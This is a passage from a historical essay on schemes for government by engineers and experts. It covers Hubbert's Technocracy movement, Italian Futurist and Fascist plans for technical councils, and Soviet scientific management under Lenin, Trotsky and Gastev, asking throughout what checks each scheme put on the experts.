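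A telephone system also has an unusually clear test of success, which is whether calls go through. Hubbert applied the same test to its staff, reasoning that because the system worked, the right people must be in the jobs. It is much harder to judge whether a continent is run well. A Technate might produce a great deal of steel but educate children badly. The people measuring its performance could make both look like success by choosing what to count, and their own jobs would depend on the result.

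### A change that nobody could refuse

Hubbert's other main defence was that the Technate was coming whether people wanted it or not. He observed that machines were producing more with fewer hours of human work. Most people lived on wages, which depended on those hours, so they would be able to buy less and less of what the machines could make. Factories would shut down for lack of customers and the price system would fail. Only people who understood the machinery could then keep it running. He concluded that whether anyone preferred this goal or another was "irrelevant".

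The first part of this was a reasonable worry in 1934. *Technocracy in Plain Terms* describes a cotton-picking machine that could replace five-sixths of all cotton pickers. But the collapse did not come in 1937 or by 1940, and the price system outlived the movement's heyday. Adair says one of the movement's clear and specific prophecies came true "in no conceivable sense". This counts heavily against an organisation that presented its statements as fact and claimed to predict with almost mathematical accuracy.

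Even a collapse would not have led automatically to a Technate. Technocrats half admitted this, warning that famine and barbarism might follow the crash and that an interval of fascism was quite possible. If several things could happen next, people have to choose among them, and their preferences matter after all. Calling the change inevitable was also convenient because, as George Soule remarked in *The New Republic* in December 1932, nobody has to worry about how to bring about an inevitable change.

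Hubbert compared resistance to the Technate with early resistance to the automobile. He wrote that rules made for horses did not suit cars, and that the problem went away only when people devised rules that did. That is true, but the car did not determine what those rules would be. The British and the Americans drive much the same vehicles on different sides of the road. Legislatures wrote the traffic laws with engineers' advice, and voters who disliked a speed limit could try to change it.

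### A vote every time you buy something

*Technocracy in Plain Terms* gave the movement's most direct answer to the charge that it would abolish democracy. Citizens would give up a vote every few years and gain "a new right to vote every day". It argued that ballots had no effect because politicians did not really run the country, whereas purchases led producers to make more of what people bought. Under the price system the rich had more of these votes than the poor, but in the Technate everyone would have the same income and so an equal voice. The public would decide what to make and leave the methods to the technicians.

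This is quite a good scheme for shoes, because sales give a planner far more detail about what people want than an election could. The Technocrats proposed, at least in principle, to let buyers decide which goods were superfluous, a decision Veblen would have left to engineers.

But the promise that the public decides what to make covers only things that one person can consume, because the certificates pay for nothing else. According to the 1938 pamphlet, nobody may use them to acquire means of production or distribution. Nor can people use their purchases to express a view about a new highway, the conduct of the police or a war. The Control takes the energy for such things out of the total before anyone receives a certificate.

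Buyers can also choose only from what the Technate offers, and because it is the only seller, a customer who dislikes its shoes cannot go to a competitor. Bellamy at least let consumers petition for a product that nobody was making. The woman at the Hudson could vote for the ferry by riding it while it ran. Once it closed, the records would show no ferry ticket sales at 125th Street, even if people there still wanted to ride.

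People also cannot dismiss anyone through this kind of daily vote. If they stop buying a radio model, the factory may change the design, but the director who approved it keeps his post until the Control moves him. The vote is not secret, because each certificate carries the voter's signature and registration number and lets the authorities see where and when he used it.

The Technocrats were open in the pamphlet that the Technate would not depend on consent. They thought that even the hardest people to please would come to like it, but that "you would have to take it whether you liked it or not". They meant this as a joke about being forced to accept the very things one wanted, but it works only if the Technocrats were right about what everyone wanted.

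### The streetcar without a platform

Scott's favourite argument was a story about streetcars. When a *New York World* reporter asked him in 1921 whether he would first have to change human nature, he asked in reply whether anyone had needed to change it to stop passengers from riding on streetcars' open platforms. In his telling, the companies' signs failed, as did the ordinances, policemen and public commissions that followed. Finally someone gave the problem to engineers, who "built cars that didn't have platforms".

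Johnston has traced Scott's retellings of the story into the late 1950s, and the movement's use of the accompanying picture even later. Hubbert made the same point more coldly. He noted in the *Technocracy Study Course* that thousands of people crossed the Hudson at 125th Street and almost nobody at 116th because the ferry ran only from 125th, and that no law was necessary. He called this a clue to "the most fundamental social control technique that exists", which is altering people's physical surroundings so that their behaviour changes automatically.

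Solving problems this way has real advantages. A closed door protects a passenger who cannot read the sign, and it works when no policeman is there. Scott also had a reasonable argument against relying on campaigns for careful driving, since better roads and lighting might prevent many accidents.

But Scott's history left out the outside pressure on companies to make streetcars safer. Johnston finds that the companies enclosed their platforms largely because they were compensating injured passengers and expected the government to order changes if they did not act. The Patent Office granted twenty patents for streetcar fenders and guards in one month of 1894. Engineers designed the safer cars, but courts and legislators gave the companies a reason to buy them. Cities also made different choices, and San Francisco kept running cable cars with open platforms.

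The streetcar story also concerns a problem that nearly everyone wants solved, which is passengers falling under the wheels. Later Technocrats applied it to much larger problems. In 1946, Technocracy member Leslie Bounds used the streetcar as a model for ending most crime by making it impossible and unnecessary. That would require decisions about property, housing and how people may live, and many of the people affected would object to the result.

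People would also find a design harder to resist than a rule. A passenger can ignore a sign, or break an ordinance and argue about it in court, but cannot stand on a platform that does not exist. Officials may also learn that a rule is bad from the number of people who ignore or break it. If engineers settle such matters through design, people need some way to object before the design is built, and to have it changed if it turns out badly. In the Technate, the engineers' superiors would make both decisions.

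## Italian Futurism and the Fascist promise of government by technicians

The Futurists, a movement of poets and painters, were Italy's most vocal advocates of government by technicians. Unlike the American Technocrats, who wanted to abolish elections, they wanted the whole country to vote the technicians into office. The Fascists promised expert councils in 1919 and kept some version of the promise for years. By the end of the 1920s, engineers held high office in Italy, but the country no longer had free elections.

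### Speed, war and museums

Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, a poet who edited a literary magazine in Milan, published *The Founding and Manifesto of Futurism* in the Paris newspaper *Le Figaro* on 20 February 1909 (Marinetti, 1909). The manifesto begins with a story in which he and his friends stay up all night and race their cars through the streets. He then meets two cyclists and ends up upside down in a ditch full of factory sludge, but climbs out filthy and delighted.

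Eleven numbered points follow, in which Marinetti praises danger, aggression and speed, and declares a roaring racing car more beautiful than the Victory of Samothrace, a famous Greek statue. He glorifies war as "the world's only hygiene", expresses scorn for women, and promises to destroy museums, libraries and academies. He then compares museums to cemeteries and invites arsonists to set fire to the library shelves.

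Machines fill the manifesto, but Marinetti admired them much as one might admire a dangerous animal. His cars snort, and he revives the wrecked one with a caress. Nobody in the story designs or repairs anything, and nothing in it resembles Taylor's stop-watch readings. Even the point about mastering nature concerns art: poetry should be a violent attack on unknown forces, to make them bow before man. (The American investor Marc Andreessen later paraphrased this sentence with "technology" in place of "poetry", as Global Nerdy's *The ugly manifesto behind the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"* points out.)

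The manifesto has no plan of government, but two of its attitudes reappear in Futurist politics. Marinetti answers the objections he imagines from readers with "We don't want to understand!" He also hopes that younger men will throw him and his friends into the wastebasket when they reach forty, so he was willing to see leaders removed as long as younger people removed them.

### Twenty technicians elected by everyone

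On 11 February 1918, the Florence magazine *L'Italia futurista* printed Marinetti's manifesto for a Futurist Political Party. The manifesto proposed to change parliament in two stages.

In the first stage, industrialists, farmers, engineers and merchants would get a fair share of the seats, and the minimum age for deputies would fall to 22. There would be as few lawyers and professors as possible, because lawyers were "always opportunists" and professors were always backward. The Senate, whose members the king appointed, would be abolished.

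The Futurists planned to abolish their proposed parliament if it did not produce good results. They would replace it with a "technical government" of 20 technicians elected by all citizens, men and women. A second body of 20 people under 30, also elected by universal suffrage, would replace the Senate. Their manifesto also demanded proportional representation, elected judges, an eight-hour day and the freedom to strike.

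The plan gave the public more power than Veblen's council or the Technate did, because voters would choose the rulers. But the manifesto set no term of office and no procedure for dismissing a technician between elections. It also didn't define who counted as a technician. If anyone could stand, the public might well elect 20 lawyers, but if candidates had to be certified first, whoever certified them would hold much of the power. Despite its name, the second body, an "assembly of control", had the stated job of exciting the government, whereas the old Senate had moderated it.

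A year later, in *Democrazia futurista*, Marinetti (1919) raised the number of rulers without explanation to 30 or 40 young "competent directors", whom the people would elect through their unions.

Marinetti gave examples of what was wrong. Putting electric light in the railway station at Caltagirone, in Sicily, had taken three years of negotiation and a volume of paperwork, and officials had spent 13 years discussing how to hand the station forecourt over to the town. The government had set aside 3 billion lire for public works that nobody was pushing forward. Since the start of the war, Italy had paid more than 9 billion lire in freight charges to foreign ships and only 1.5 billion to Italian ones. Marinetti thought the state should have bought ships in 1915 and 1916, while they were cheap. He also praised prefabricated ships, in which every part has a number and the fitter simply follows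 the drawing.

An engineer could easily have shared these complaints, but most of them concern ministries and decrees rather than parliament, and a government of 20 technicians would have needed ministries too. Part of Marinetti's remedy was also less government. He wanted the state to lift export bans and let industrial consortia take over the supply of raw materials under its supervision. His technicians would have left much of the work to the owners, unlike Veblen's engineers, who would have directed all the main industries.

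### Volt's assembly and the nine young people

The Futurist Vincenzo Fani Ciotti, who wrote as Volt, produced the most careful version of the plan. Marinetti reprinted his article in full in *Democrazia futurista*.

Volt wanted to replace the 508 deputies with an assembly of representatives from agricultural, industrial and workers' unions. Joining a union would be voluntary, and people who stayed out would have no say in the assembly, like people who abstain in an ordinary election. Because he disliked the rule of numbers, he proposed to weight each union by the importance of its economic function rather than by its size. A union of metal manufacturers would have as many representatives as a union of metalworkers, although the workers were far more numerous.

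If a union of 200 manufacturers and a union of 100,000 workers each get ten seats, one manufacturer has the same weight as 500 workers. Volt expected his fellow Futurist Emilio Settimelli to call this undemocratic, and wrote that he did not give a damn.

A deeper problem with the rule than inequality is that someone has to decide how important metalworking is compared with farming or teaching, and nobody can settle that by measurement. Whoever decides also sets the balance of the assembly before anyone votes.

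Volt was unusual among supporters of expert rule in thinking that experts had a characteristic fault. Technicians, he wrote, are conservative by nature and slip easily into routine, and they had bitterly opposed the greatest inventions. He still preferred people who knew their business to the deputies, but he wanted something to push them. He therefore took up Marinetti's idea of an *Eccitatorio*, or "exciter", and gave it definite powers:

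- It would have nine members, none over 30, whom all citizens would elect directly every year.
- It would deal with questions that were not mainly economic.
- It could propose economic laws, but the union assembly would have the final vote on them.
- The union assembly could veto its decisions if they affected the economy.
- A popular referendum would settle conflicts between the two bodies.

Under this plan, people outside the technical assembly could challenge it and the public could sometimes overrule it, which was more oversight than Bellamy, Veblen or Technocracy Inc. offered. But Volt mentioned an executive without saying who would appoint it. He gave foreign policy to this executive and to referendums, then a page later gave all non-economic questions to the nine young people. He admitted that the plan was only a sketch and asked readers to send in their own solutions.

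### Two reasons to get rid of parliament

These texts contain two different justifications: that technicians are more competent than politicians, and that creative force should not be restrained at all.

The argument from competence can be tested. If technicians took over shipping and Italy went on paying billions to foreign shipowners, people would have reason to doubt them. Anyone who accepts the argument should want the public to see the results, since the technicians' right to govern depends on them. The argument also gives engineers no special standing on matters outside their expertise, such as divorce, which the Futurists wanted to make easy.

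The argument from force has no similar limit. Right after Volt's article, Marinetti explained that the *Eccitatorio* was needed to tear things out of the human brain, including the need for laws, police and morality and the fear of total liberty. *Che cos'è il futurismo*, a leaflet from around 1920 by Marinetti, Settimelli and Mario Carli, called for a technical government of the young and, in the same paragraph, for the abolition of courts, police forces, prisons and standing armies. It demanded every liberty except the liberty to be backward, cowardly, parasitic or anti-Italian. It did not explain who would decide, without courts, whether someone was a parasite.

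If caution is the main vice, a leader's mistake is no reason to put a check on him, and an objection only shows that the person making it is timid. Taylor's reason for ignoring labourers' objections at least implied that someone who understood the science might find an error, whereas Marinetti's position gave no weight even to an expert's objection.

The two justifications also lead to different kinds of government. Marinetti thought the war had proved that methodical preparation failed and improvisation triumphed. Yet methodical preparation was more or less what Taylor's planning departments did, and Marinetti's own numbered ship parts fit together because of it. *Lo spettacolo universale*, an essay on his politics, argues that he reduced technology to a kind of primordial energy. That would explain why he celebrated machines but showed so little interest in the habits of the people who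 designed them.

It is unclear how literally the Futurists meant this. The historian Maddalena Carli (2010), in *Un movimento artistico crea un partito politico*, notes that Settimelli called the party programme a "psychological directive". Volt's article seems too detailed to fit that description, but he was one writer in a movement that enjoyed provocation.

### From technical councils to competence groups

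Benito Mussolini founded the Fasci di combattimento, the first Fascist organisation, in Milan on 23 March 1919. Futurists attended the founding meeting, and Maddalena Carli writes that their leaders helped draft the organisation's platform. The programme the Fascists published that June demanded votes for women, proportional representation and the abolition of the Senate, all of which had been in the Futurist manifesto.

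The programme also demanded national technical councils for labour, industry, transport, public health and communications. Professional and trade bodies would elect the councils, which could legislate and elect a general commissioner with the powers of a minister. On paper, engineers could have helped make railway law without first persuading a parliament dominated by lawyers. But they would have shared that power with other trades, and the programme also called for a parliament elected by universal suffrage.

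In November 1919, a list that included both Mussolini and Marinetti won fewer than 5,000 votes in Milan and no seats. Marinetti left the Fascist leadership in 1920, as Mussolini looked for allies further to the right.

The Fascist Party's 1921 programme kept the technical councils after the break. It assigned them questions that concerned people as producers and left parliament those that concerned people as citizens. Volt had earlier made nearly the same division, between economic matters and everything else. The division is hard to apply, because closing a railway affects its passengers as well as its workers and the factories that use it.

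Massimo Rocca, a former anarchist, took the promise of competence more seriously than most Fascists did. He organised "competence groups", committees of experts who were to study and advise on particular branches of industry and administration. He hoped that knowledge would count for more in the party than the violence by which many local bosses had risen.

Rocca's competence groups depended on the people he was criticising. Their authority came from the party and its Grand Council, which first met officially in January 1923, in Mussolini's private apartment at a Rome hotel. According to the legal historian Lacchè, the Council put Rocca in charge of a competence group for constitutional reform on 1 May 1923. That spring it also chose senior party organiser Michele Bianchi's plan for a new electoral law over rival proposals. The resulting law gave two-thirds of the seats to the leading list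 if it won at least a quarter of the votes, which greatly helped the party without giving experts any particular advantage.

In September 1923 Rocca attacked the local bosses in print, and the party executive expelled him. Mussolini had the punishment reduced to a suspension, but the party expelled Rocca for good in 1924 and the groups faded away. The groups had no legal powers and no members outside the party's reach, so Rocca had little to bargain with once the bosses turned on him.

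### What engineers gained and what the party kept

Some engineers did very well under Fascism. Giuseppe Belluzzo, a steam turbine specialist who taught at the Milan Polytechnic, became Minister of National Economy in 1925 and Minister of Education in 1928. His career was technocratic only in the sense that an engineer sat in the cabinet, since Mussolini chose him and replaced him in 1929.

A 1923 law protected the whole profession by reserving the title of engineer for people with the proper diploma and setting up a professional register. This helped qualified engineers considerably, because they could now keep unqualified competitors from using the title. The law was nearly the opposite of what the Futurists had asked for in their 1918 manifesto, which proposed devaluing academic diplomas.

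A Fascist syndicate represented engineers, but a 1926 law made all such bodies dependent on the government. The state would recognise only one union for each occupation, and its leaders had to show "secure national faith". The government had to approve their appointment and could withdraw its approval at any time. The same law banned strikes, so Italian engineers lost the legal right to the kind of strike that Veblen had imagined.

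People outside the technical organisation could therefore remove its leaders. But this power belonged to a dictatorship, which answered to no voters and could remove an engineer for his opinions as easily as for his mistakes.

The 1926 law was the work of Alfredo Rocco, a jurist and Minister of Justice. It laid the ground for corporatism, in which people are represented by occupation or industry instead of, or as well as, by place and party. Chiodi (2019) writes that Rocco accused liberalism, democracy and socialism of undermining the nation, and saw modern life as a history of cartels, firms, classes and unions rather than of individuals. If he was right about modern life, elections that count people as individuals misrepresent society.

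This argument is based on interests rather than skill. A delegate of the metal industry sits in a corporatist body because he belongs to the industry, however competent he is. The regime could still present the result as government by people who knew their trades. Volt had recommended his unions in roughly the same terms.

Under an electoral law of 1928, unions and other approved bodies proposed about 1,000 candidates for the Chamber of Deputies. The Grand Council, a party committee, chose 400 of them, and voters could accept or reject the whole list. In 1929 more than 98 per cent voted yes. The law gave unions representation much as Volt had wanted, but without his annually elected second body or his referendums between rival institutions.

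In 1934 the government set up 22 corporations, each covering a branch of the economy, with employers, workers and party members on their councils. The corporations could draft economic rules only with Mussolini's assent. In 1939 a Chamber of Fasces and Corporations replaced the Chamber of Deputies, which ended even the yes-or-no vote.

The most powerful expert in Fascist Italy was probably Alberto Beneduce, a statistician and former reformist socialist rather than an engineer. He ran the state holding company IRI from 1933, when it took over the industrial shares of Italy's failing banks. *Alberto Beneduce, a technocrat in the fascist era* observes that the major political historians of Fascism treated him as a marginal figure, though he controlled a large part of Italian industry. He seems to have been fairly free to act as he chose. That freedom lasted because Mussolini trusted him, and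 Italy had no freely elected body that could have examined his decisions.

### Whether engineers followed the Futurists

The Futurists loved machines and called for government by technicians, and Fascism then put engineers in office, but there is not much evidence that the Futurists shaped what Italian engineers believed.

There is better evidence that the Futurists influenced Fascist politicians. They helped write the 1919 Fascist platform, and Giuseppe Bottai, who became an editor of the Futurist party newspaper *Roma futurista* that June, was Minister of Corporations ten years later. But Bottai was not an engineer, and syndicalists, who wanted unions to run industry, also promoted representation by trade in 1919. The platform's technical councils could have come from either group or both.

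The Futurist party was tiny. Marinetti counted 27 people at a meeting in December 1918, and Maddalena Carli reports that historians agree the party never reached the "hundreds and hundreds" of members that its newspaper claimed. It had branches in several cities, but its followers came mainly from artistic and literary circles and from restless war veterans. Engineers do not appear among them as a group. Perhaps the best-known Futurist with technical training was the architect Antonio Sant'Elia, who died in the war before the party existed.

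The Futurists may well have taken ideas from industry, rather than the other way round. Marinetti relied for his economic proposals on Filippo Carli, secretary of the Brescia Chamber of Commerce, and Umberto Notari, who edited an industrial magazine. *Tecnocrazia e politica in Italia dalla crisi del 1907 al primo dopoguerra* (Benegiamo and Nardone, 2014) traces a plan for a government of technocrats to Italian industrialists, who drew it up after the financial crisis of 1907 and pursued it into the postwar years. An engineer who liked the idea could therefore have learned it from his employer without reading a Futurist manifesto.

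Stronger evidence of Futurist influence would be engineers' journals that cited Marinetti, or syndicate leaders who had belonged to his party. Marinetti's own later claims do not help much. In his 1923 manifesto *I diritti artistici propugnati dai futuristi italiani*, he told the new government that Fascism's arrival in power had fulfilled the Futurists' minimum programme. His summary of that programme included Italian pride, the love of danger, violence as a decisive argument, the glorification of war and the religion of speed, all of which belong to the argument from force. Engineers who joined the Fascist syndicate had more ordinary reasons, such as protecting their title and finding work, and they could have held these without having read Marinetti.

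## Soviet scientific management and the engineers who wanted autonomy

Russia had barely had a parliament, whereas the Italian Fascists had to dismantle one. The tsar conceded an elected Duma after the revolution of 1905 and dissolved it twice in its first two years. After he fell in 1917, voters elected a Constituent Assembly. By the time it met, the Bolsheviks, Lenin's wing of Russian socialism, had seized power. They closed the assembly in January 1918 after a single sitting.

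The bodies that could check managers and engineers were mostly in the factories. Workers elected factory committees, joined trade unions and sent deputies to the soviets, the councils in whose name the Bolsheviks ruled. A November 1917 decree on workers' control gave workers' representatives access to firms' books and letters and made the representatives' decisions binding on owners. Some committees dismissed their managers. Many Russian workers held these powers for a few months, though no scheme from Bellamy's to Volt's had offered them.

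The attempt to run Soviet industry through unions and committees went badly. Merkle describes workers bartering spare parts for food, and production breaking down partly because the revolution had chased out the engineers. But war and hunger would have hurt output under almost any management, so this is weak evidence against the committees. The attempt was also short. Lenin was already telling workers to obey individual managers in April 1918, although American Heritage's *How America Helped Build Soviet Machine* says the Bolsheviks spent 1917 to 1921 trying desperately to turn industry over to unions and committees.

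### Lenin changes his mind about Taylor

Lenin initially opposed scientific management. In *A "Scientific" System of Sweating*, a newspaper article, Lenin (1913) cited figures on iron loading from Taylor's book. The number of loaders had fallen from 500 to 140, putting hundreds out of work. Each remaining man moved 59 tons instead of 16, and his pay had risen from 2.30 to 3.75 rubles. Lenin wrote that if a loader died young, plenty more were waiting at the gate.

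A year later, in *The Taylor System*, Lenin (1914) described how American experts fixed an electric lamp to a worker's arm and photographed its path to find unnecessary movements. They filmed a mechanic for a whole day, then gave him a higher bench and a boy to hand him the parts. Within a few days he was assembling a machine in a quarter of the time. Lenin complained that pay rose by half at most and soon fell back.

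In 1914 Lenin also complained that capitalists rationalised work only inside the factory. Outside it, goods passed through hundreds of middlemen who did not know what anyone needed, a waste that Veblen would attack five years later. Lenin thought Taylor was unwittingly preparing for a time when workers would appoint their own committees to apply the same principles to all of society's labour and cut their working hours by three-quarters. So even then he did not object to measuring work, as long as workers' committees controlled it.

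By 1916 Lenin was reading Taylor closely. In his *Notebook "β"*, he put three exclamation marks after a figure for tons per worker before the reform, and wrote "sic!!" beside a warning that backward workers would resist at first. In *The State and Revolution* (1917), he supposed that the work of government could become simple enough for any citizen to take a turn at it. Bellamy's Dr Leete had said much the same about running industry. If they were right, there would be no need for experts, and so no reason to worry about their power.

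Lenin changed his view after a few months in office. In *The Immediate Tasks of the Soviet Government*, published in April 1918, he wrote that the transition to socialism was impossible without experts. He called the Russian "a bad worker compared with people in advanced countries" and blamed this on tsarism and the remains of serfdom. He wrote that Taylor's system combined "the refined brutality of bourgeois exploitation" with some of the greatest scientific achievements in the study of work. He wanted Russia to teach it, try it out and adapt it to socialist ends.

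Lenin also wanted to pay specialists high salaries. He supposed, for illustration, that Russia needed 1,000 first-class specialists at 25,000 rubles a year each. That was about four times what a people's commissar, the Soviet equivalent of a minister, could earn at the maximum of 500 rubles a month before family allowances. With bonuses and foreign recruits, the bill might reach 100 million rubles. Lenin called this a "tribute" and a step backward, and admitted that high salaries would corrupt people. He thought workers could stop paying the tribute within a year if they organised their own accounting and discipline.

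### One-man management

Lenin defended a recent decree that had given individual railway executives what he called dictatorial powers. His defence became the case for one-man management, the rule that a single appointed director, rather than a workers' committee, runs a factory.

Lenin argued first that the decree did not violate socialist principles, because any state uses coercion and revolutionary classes had often ruled through individuals. He judged such rule by whether the individual acted for the exploited majority. He then argued that large-scale industry made individual authority necessary. Machine production joins the labour of thousands, so it needs strict unity of will, which he thought they could achieve only "by thousands subordinating their will to the will of one". If everyone were disciplined and politically conscious, the director would be like the conductor of an orchestra.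 Otherwise he might have to be a dictator. Lenin thought "unquestioning subordination to a single will" was essential in either case.

Somebody must give orders while a railway is running, because trains need a common timetable and a crew cannot vote at every signal. This does not settle who should appoint him, or whether the crew may replace him at the end of the month. An orchestra is also a doubtful example of work that needs one person in charge. Persimfans, founded by musicians in Moscow in 1922, played without a conductor for about ten years, though it needed far more rehearsal than would probably be practical for a railway.

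Lenin partly recognized this difficulty. He limited the dictatorship of individuals to particular work processes and "purely executive functions", and wrote that firmer dictatorship required more varied forms of "control from below". Workers would argue at public meetings but obey at work, and they could recall their deputies from the soviets at any time.

This was a version of the division between ends and means, with the soviets choosing the goals. But voters could remove a director by recalling a deputy only if the soviet controlled the director's appointment and they could replace the deputy with someone who disagreed with the government. In June 1918 the Bolsheviks expelled their main socialist rivals, the Mensheviks, along with the Right Socialist-Revolutionaries, from the central executive of the soviets, which left voters with much less choice.

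The trade unionist David Riazanov proposed instead that the government set a minimum level of production and that each industry's union be collectively responsible for meeting it. He begged the Bolsheviks not to adopt a system that Western workers had resisted for years, warning that it would exploit the swift and break the weak. The Bolshevik leaders replied that collective responsibility would be a cover for sabotage. When the Mensheviks protested too, Lenin answered that using capitalist managers was not capitalism as long as workers' commissars "watch the manager's every step". Workers would now have to rely on the commissars to inspect the managers. By the end of 1920, individual directors ran most of the large factories.

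### The locomotives and the unchecked figures

One-man management dealt with who should give orders in a factory. The party's leaders also had to decide what to do about the whole economy, and they knew very little about industry. In late 1919 Yuri Lomonosov, an engineer in charge of transport, showed them a diagram of what he called the locomotive epidemic.

About 60 per cent of Russia's engines were out of order, and the railways needed another 25 per cent to haul their own firewood, leaving 15 per cent for everything else. Once 75 per cent were broken, the railways could carry only their own fuel. Lomonosov pointed to a date in 1920 and said that death would come then. Leon Trotsky, the commissar for war, later recalled that none of the leaders in the room understood the technical details of the calculation.

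Trotsky wanted to run labour like the army. The state would conscript workers, move them where it needed them and put deserters in concentration camps. He told the party that the useful side of Taylorism, the sensible use of human strength, had always been close to militarism. He relied for information about the condition of industry on an American Taylorist he called Kili, who reported that loafing took up about half of working time and that workers spent 80 per cent of their energy on finding food. Trotsky said "I did not check these data", but he trusted Kili because of Kili's excellent reputation in America.

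Kili may have been right about the loafing, since hungry people spend a lot of time looking for food. But his second figure might have been a reason to feed them before conscripting them. Merkle thinks such engineers had considerable influence because they controlled the statistics. They had no formal power over the party's leaders, but the leaders had no other way to find out what was happening.

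Trotsky got the railways running again, with standardised repairs and central control of the transport workers' union. Opposition to his methods grew inside the party, where the Workers' Opposition wanted unions to run industry. In March 1921 sailors at the Kronstadt naval base rebelled and demanded freely elected soviets. The government crushed the revolt and the party banned organised factions, which left supporters of workers' control with no lawful way to organise.

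### Teaching a worker to strike a chisel

In the 1920s the Soviet version of scientific management was called the scientific organisation of labour, or NOT from its Russian initials. Its best-known promoter was Aleksei Gastev, a poet and former metalworker who had left Lenin's party for syndicalism in 1907. He ran the Central Institute of Labour in Moscow, which opened in 1920. The notes to *The Social Research on Operation at the Central Institute of Labor* (Gastev and Petrov, 2026) quote a letter that Lenin wrote on Gastev's behalf in June 1921. Gastev wanted about half a million gold rubles for equipment. Lenin told a finance official that this was impossible, but asked if they could buy at least something in Germany with "the Romanov money".

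Gastev started with a single movement, the blow of a hammer on a chisel. A Soviet handbook of 1923 explains how researchers could study such a movement. They fixed small electric bulbs to the worker's arm and opened a camera shutter while he worked, so the bulbs drew white lines on the plate. A slotted disk spinning in front of the lens cut these lines into dashes. Each dash covered the same length of time, so a longer dash meant a faster movement, and researchers could work out speed, acceleration and force. In 1914, Lenin had cited much the same technique as an example of exploitation.

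The institute then taught the movement in a replica of a factory. Visitors described trainees gripping a hammer that a machine moved for them until they had learned the rhythm. Taylor had written a separate instruction card for each job, but Gastev wrote general cards that could apply to any operation. Once trainees mastered the basic movements, devices at the workbench helped them adapt to particular tasks.

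Gastev called his training method *ustanovka*, a word that can mean installation, setup or orientation. He contrasted it with drill, by which he meant mere repetition, and said *ustanovka* would make workers creative and able to combine operations in new ways. He had a much higher opinion of workers than Taylor did. But although his institute taught them to strike a chisel extremely well, it gave them no more power in the factory, and Gastev offered them no say in what they made, how fast they had to make it or who managed them.

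Platon Kerzhentsev, a Bolshevik journalist and theatre theorist, thought Gastev's approach was too narrow. He led a rival group of party administrators and in 1923 founded the Time League, which wanted ordinary people to rationalise their own lives and workplaces. Members recorded on cards how they spent each day, set up cells in factories, offices and army units, and campaigned against lateness and long meetings.

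In principle, a clerk with a record of wasted hours could use it to embarrass the superior who had wasted them. But the League had no power to make officials change anything, and it lasted only about two years.

Nadezhda Krupskaya, a Bolshevik educator and Lenin's wife, wanted to apply Taylor's methods to the government. In *Taylor's System and Organization*, Krupskaya (1921) blamed bureaucracy on bad organisation rather than bad people. She imagined an office of ten people whose jobs nobody had defined. Two are overwhelmed and the other eight have no clear duties, so the head hires ten more, and the work goes no better.

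Her remedy was to write down the duties of every employee, from the commissar to the last messenger, and then check the results. Senior officials would see only short summaries comparing current figures with past averages or norms, leaving them time to think. She also mocked a proposal to abolish all posts between a commissar and the technical staff, because the commissar would have had to hand out several thousand tasks a day.

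Krupskaya disagreed with Taylor about who should apply his methods. She wrote that he had relied on managers because workers in a capitalist firm gained nothing from higher output. Under Soviet rule, she thought, the whole workforce should learn and use the methods. Her written job descriptions would also have made it easier to identify who was responsible for a mistake. But she defined bureaucracy as negligence, confusion and an inability to work, so an efficient office that ignored the public would not count as bureaucratic. She also gave the public no right to see an office's reports.

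### Targets without studies

Soviet enthusiasm for scientific management extended far beyond industrial specialists. The Charnel-House's *Including Gastev's landmark book* (2011) notes that avant-garde architects also took it up. Walter Polakov, a former member of Gantt's New Machine, came to Moscow as a consultant and used Gantt charts to draw up the first five-year plan, which began in 1928. But Soviet managers seldom applied the methods successfully, and factory practice often had little to do with Taylor's procedure.

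Taylor's team at Bethlehem had spent weeks varying the load on a shovel before setting a task, but Soviet planners tended to choose the target first and leave the factory to work out how to meet it. Merkle collects foreign engineers' accounts of the results. Workers on piece rates ran imported machines until they smoked, because stopping to fill the oil cups would have cost them their wages. When managers also put machine repair on piecework, a specialist set a time for each part without understanding the job. Workers had sometimes sold parts of the machine for food by the time they came to reassemble it. In 1931 the Ford assembly line at Gorky was carrying trucks, buses and cars, with no two vehicles of the same type.

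In 1935, after the coal miner Alexei Stakhanov broke a production record, the government began to celebrate workers who did the same. An engineer at a steel plant in Nikopol later described how he arranged such a record on the party's orders. He put the best workers, tools and materials into one shift, which beat its quota by 8 per cent in front of reporters. The other two shifts lost more output than that shift had gained, and their workers looked lazy by comparison.

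Merkle argues that this was still Taylorism, with the outside restraints removed. American law and unions had limited how hard an employer could push workers, and Stalin had destroyed their Soviet equivalents. One could also reasonably say that a target set without a study is not scientific management at all, and that Lenin praised Taylor mainly to make his government look modern. Either way, the system badly needed people who could report that a quota was impossible, but the engineers at Nikopol knew that anyone who objected would be treated as a saboteur.

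### Experts who decided and Communists who signed

Engineers had been much freer to object in the 1920s. Most senior engineers then were "old specialists", who had trained before 1917 and kept working under Soviet rule. Kojevnikov argues in *Science as Co-Producer of Soviet Polity* that they and their scientific colleagues had far more political influence under the Bolsheviks before 1928 than under the tsar.

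His best example is the electrification plan of 1920, which proposed 27 large regional power stations and a high-voltage network across much of European Russia. Many Bolsheviks thought it foolish to start on this when the existing factories and railways were barely working. The commission that wrote the plan had only one old Bolshevik, Gleb Krzhizhanovsky, and the rest were specialists from outside the party. Lenin took their side, and the commission then became Gosplan, the state planning committee. Engineers had helped to choose one of the country's main goals, as well as the means of reaching it.

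Non-Communist engineers also ran much of industry from day to day. Fitzpatrick, in *Stalin and the Making of a New Elite, 1928-1939*, reports that only 138 Communist engineers worked in Soviet industrial enterprises in 1928. A typical director was a former worker with little schooling and no knowledge of the industry. He often got on well with his experts because they made the decisions while he signed the papers and went to the meetings.

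In 1930 party leaders gave congress delegates extracts from the interrogations of arrested experts. In one, an engineer called Khabarov explained how his trust had chosen a telephone system. The political police complained about the choice to the trust's Communist chairman. Khabarov had recommended the system himself, but the chairman passed him the complaint, asked if he had any enemies, and let him write the reply. Prisoners will say many things under pressure, so none of this is certain. But Fitzpatrick points out that the extracts contain almost nothing about the bizarre conspiracies to which some of the men later confessed, and the behaviour they describe is quite ordinary.

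The story also shows that a formal right of inspection is of little use to someone who cannot understand what he is inspecting. The chairman could have dismissed Khabarov, but he had no independent way to judge telephone systems. A second engineer with no stake in the choice would have helped him more than the police did.

### Palchinsky and the human element

Peter Palchinsky, a mining engineer born in 1875, thought engineers should have a larger and more open part in such decisions. In 1901 the tsar's government sent him to Ukraine to find out why coal production was falling. According to *Stalin's Collision Course With 20th-Century Technology*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of Loren Graham's biography of him, he sent back neat tables and drawings of how the miners lived. Four families shared each house, with earthen floors and poor sanitation. He made no political comment, but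 when he tried to publish the findings, the authorities exiled him to Siberia.

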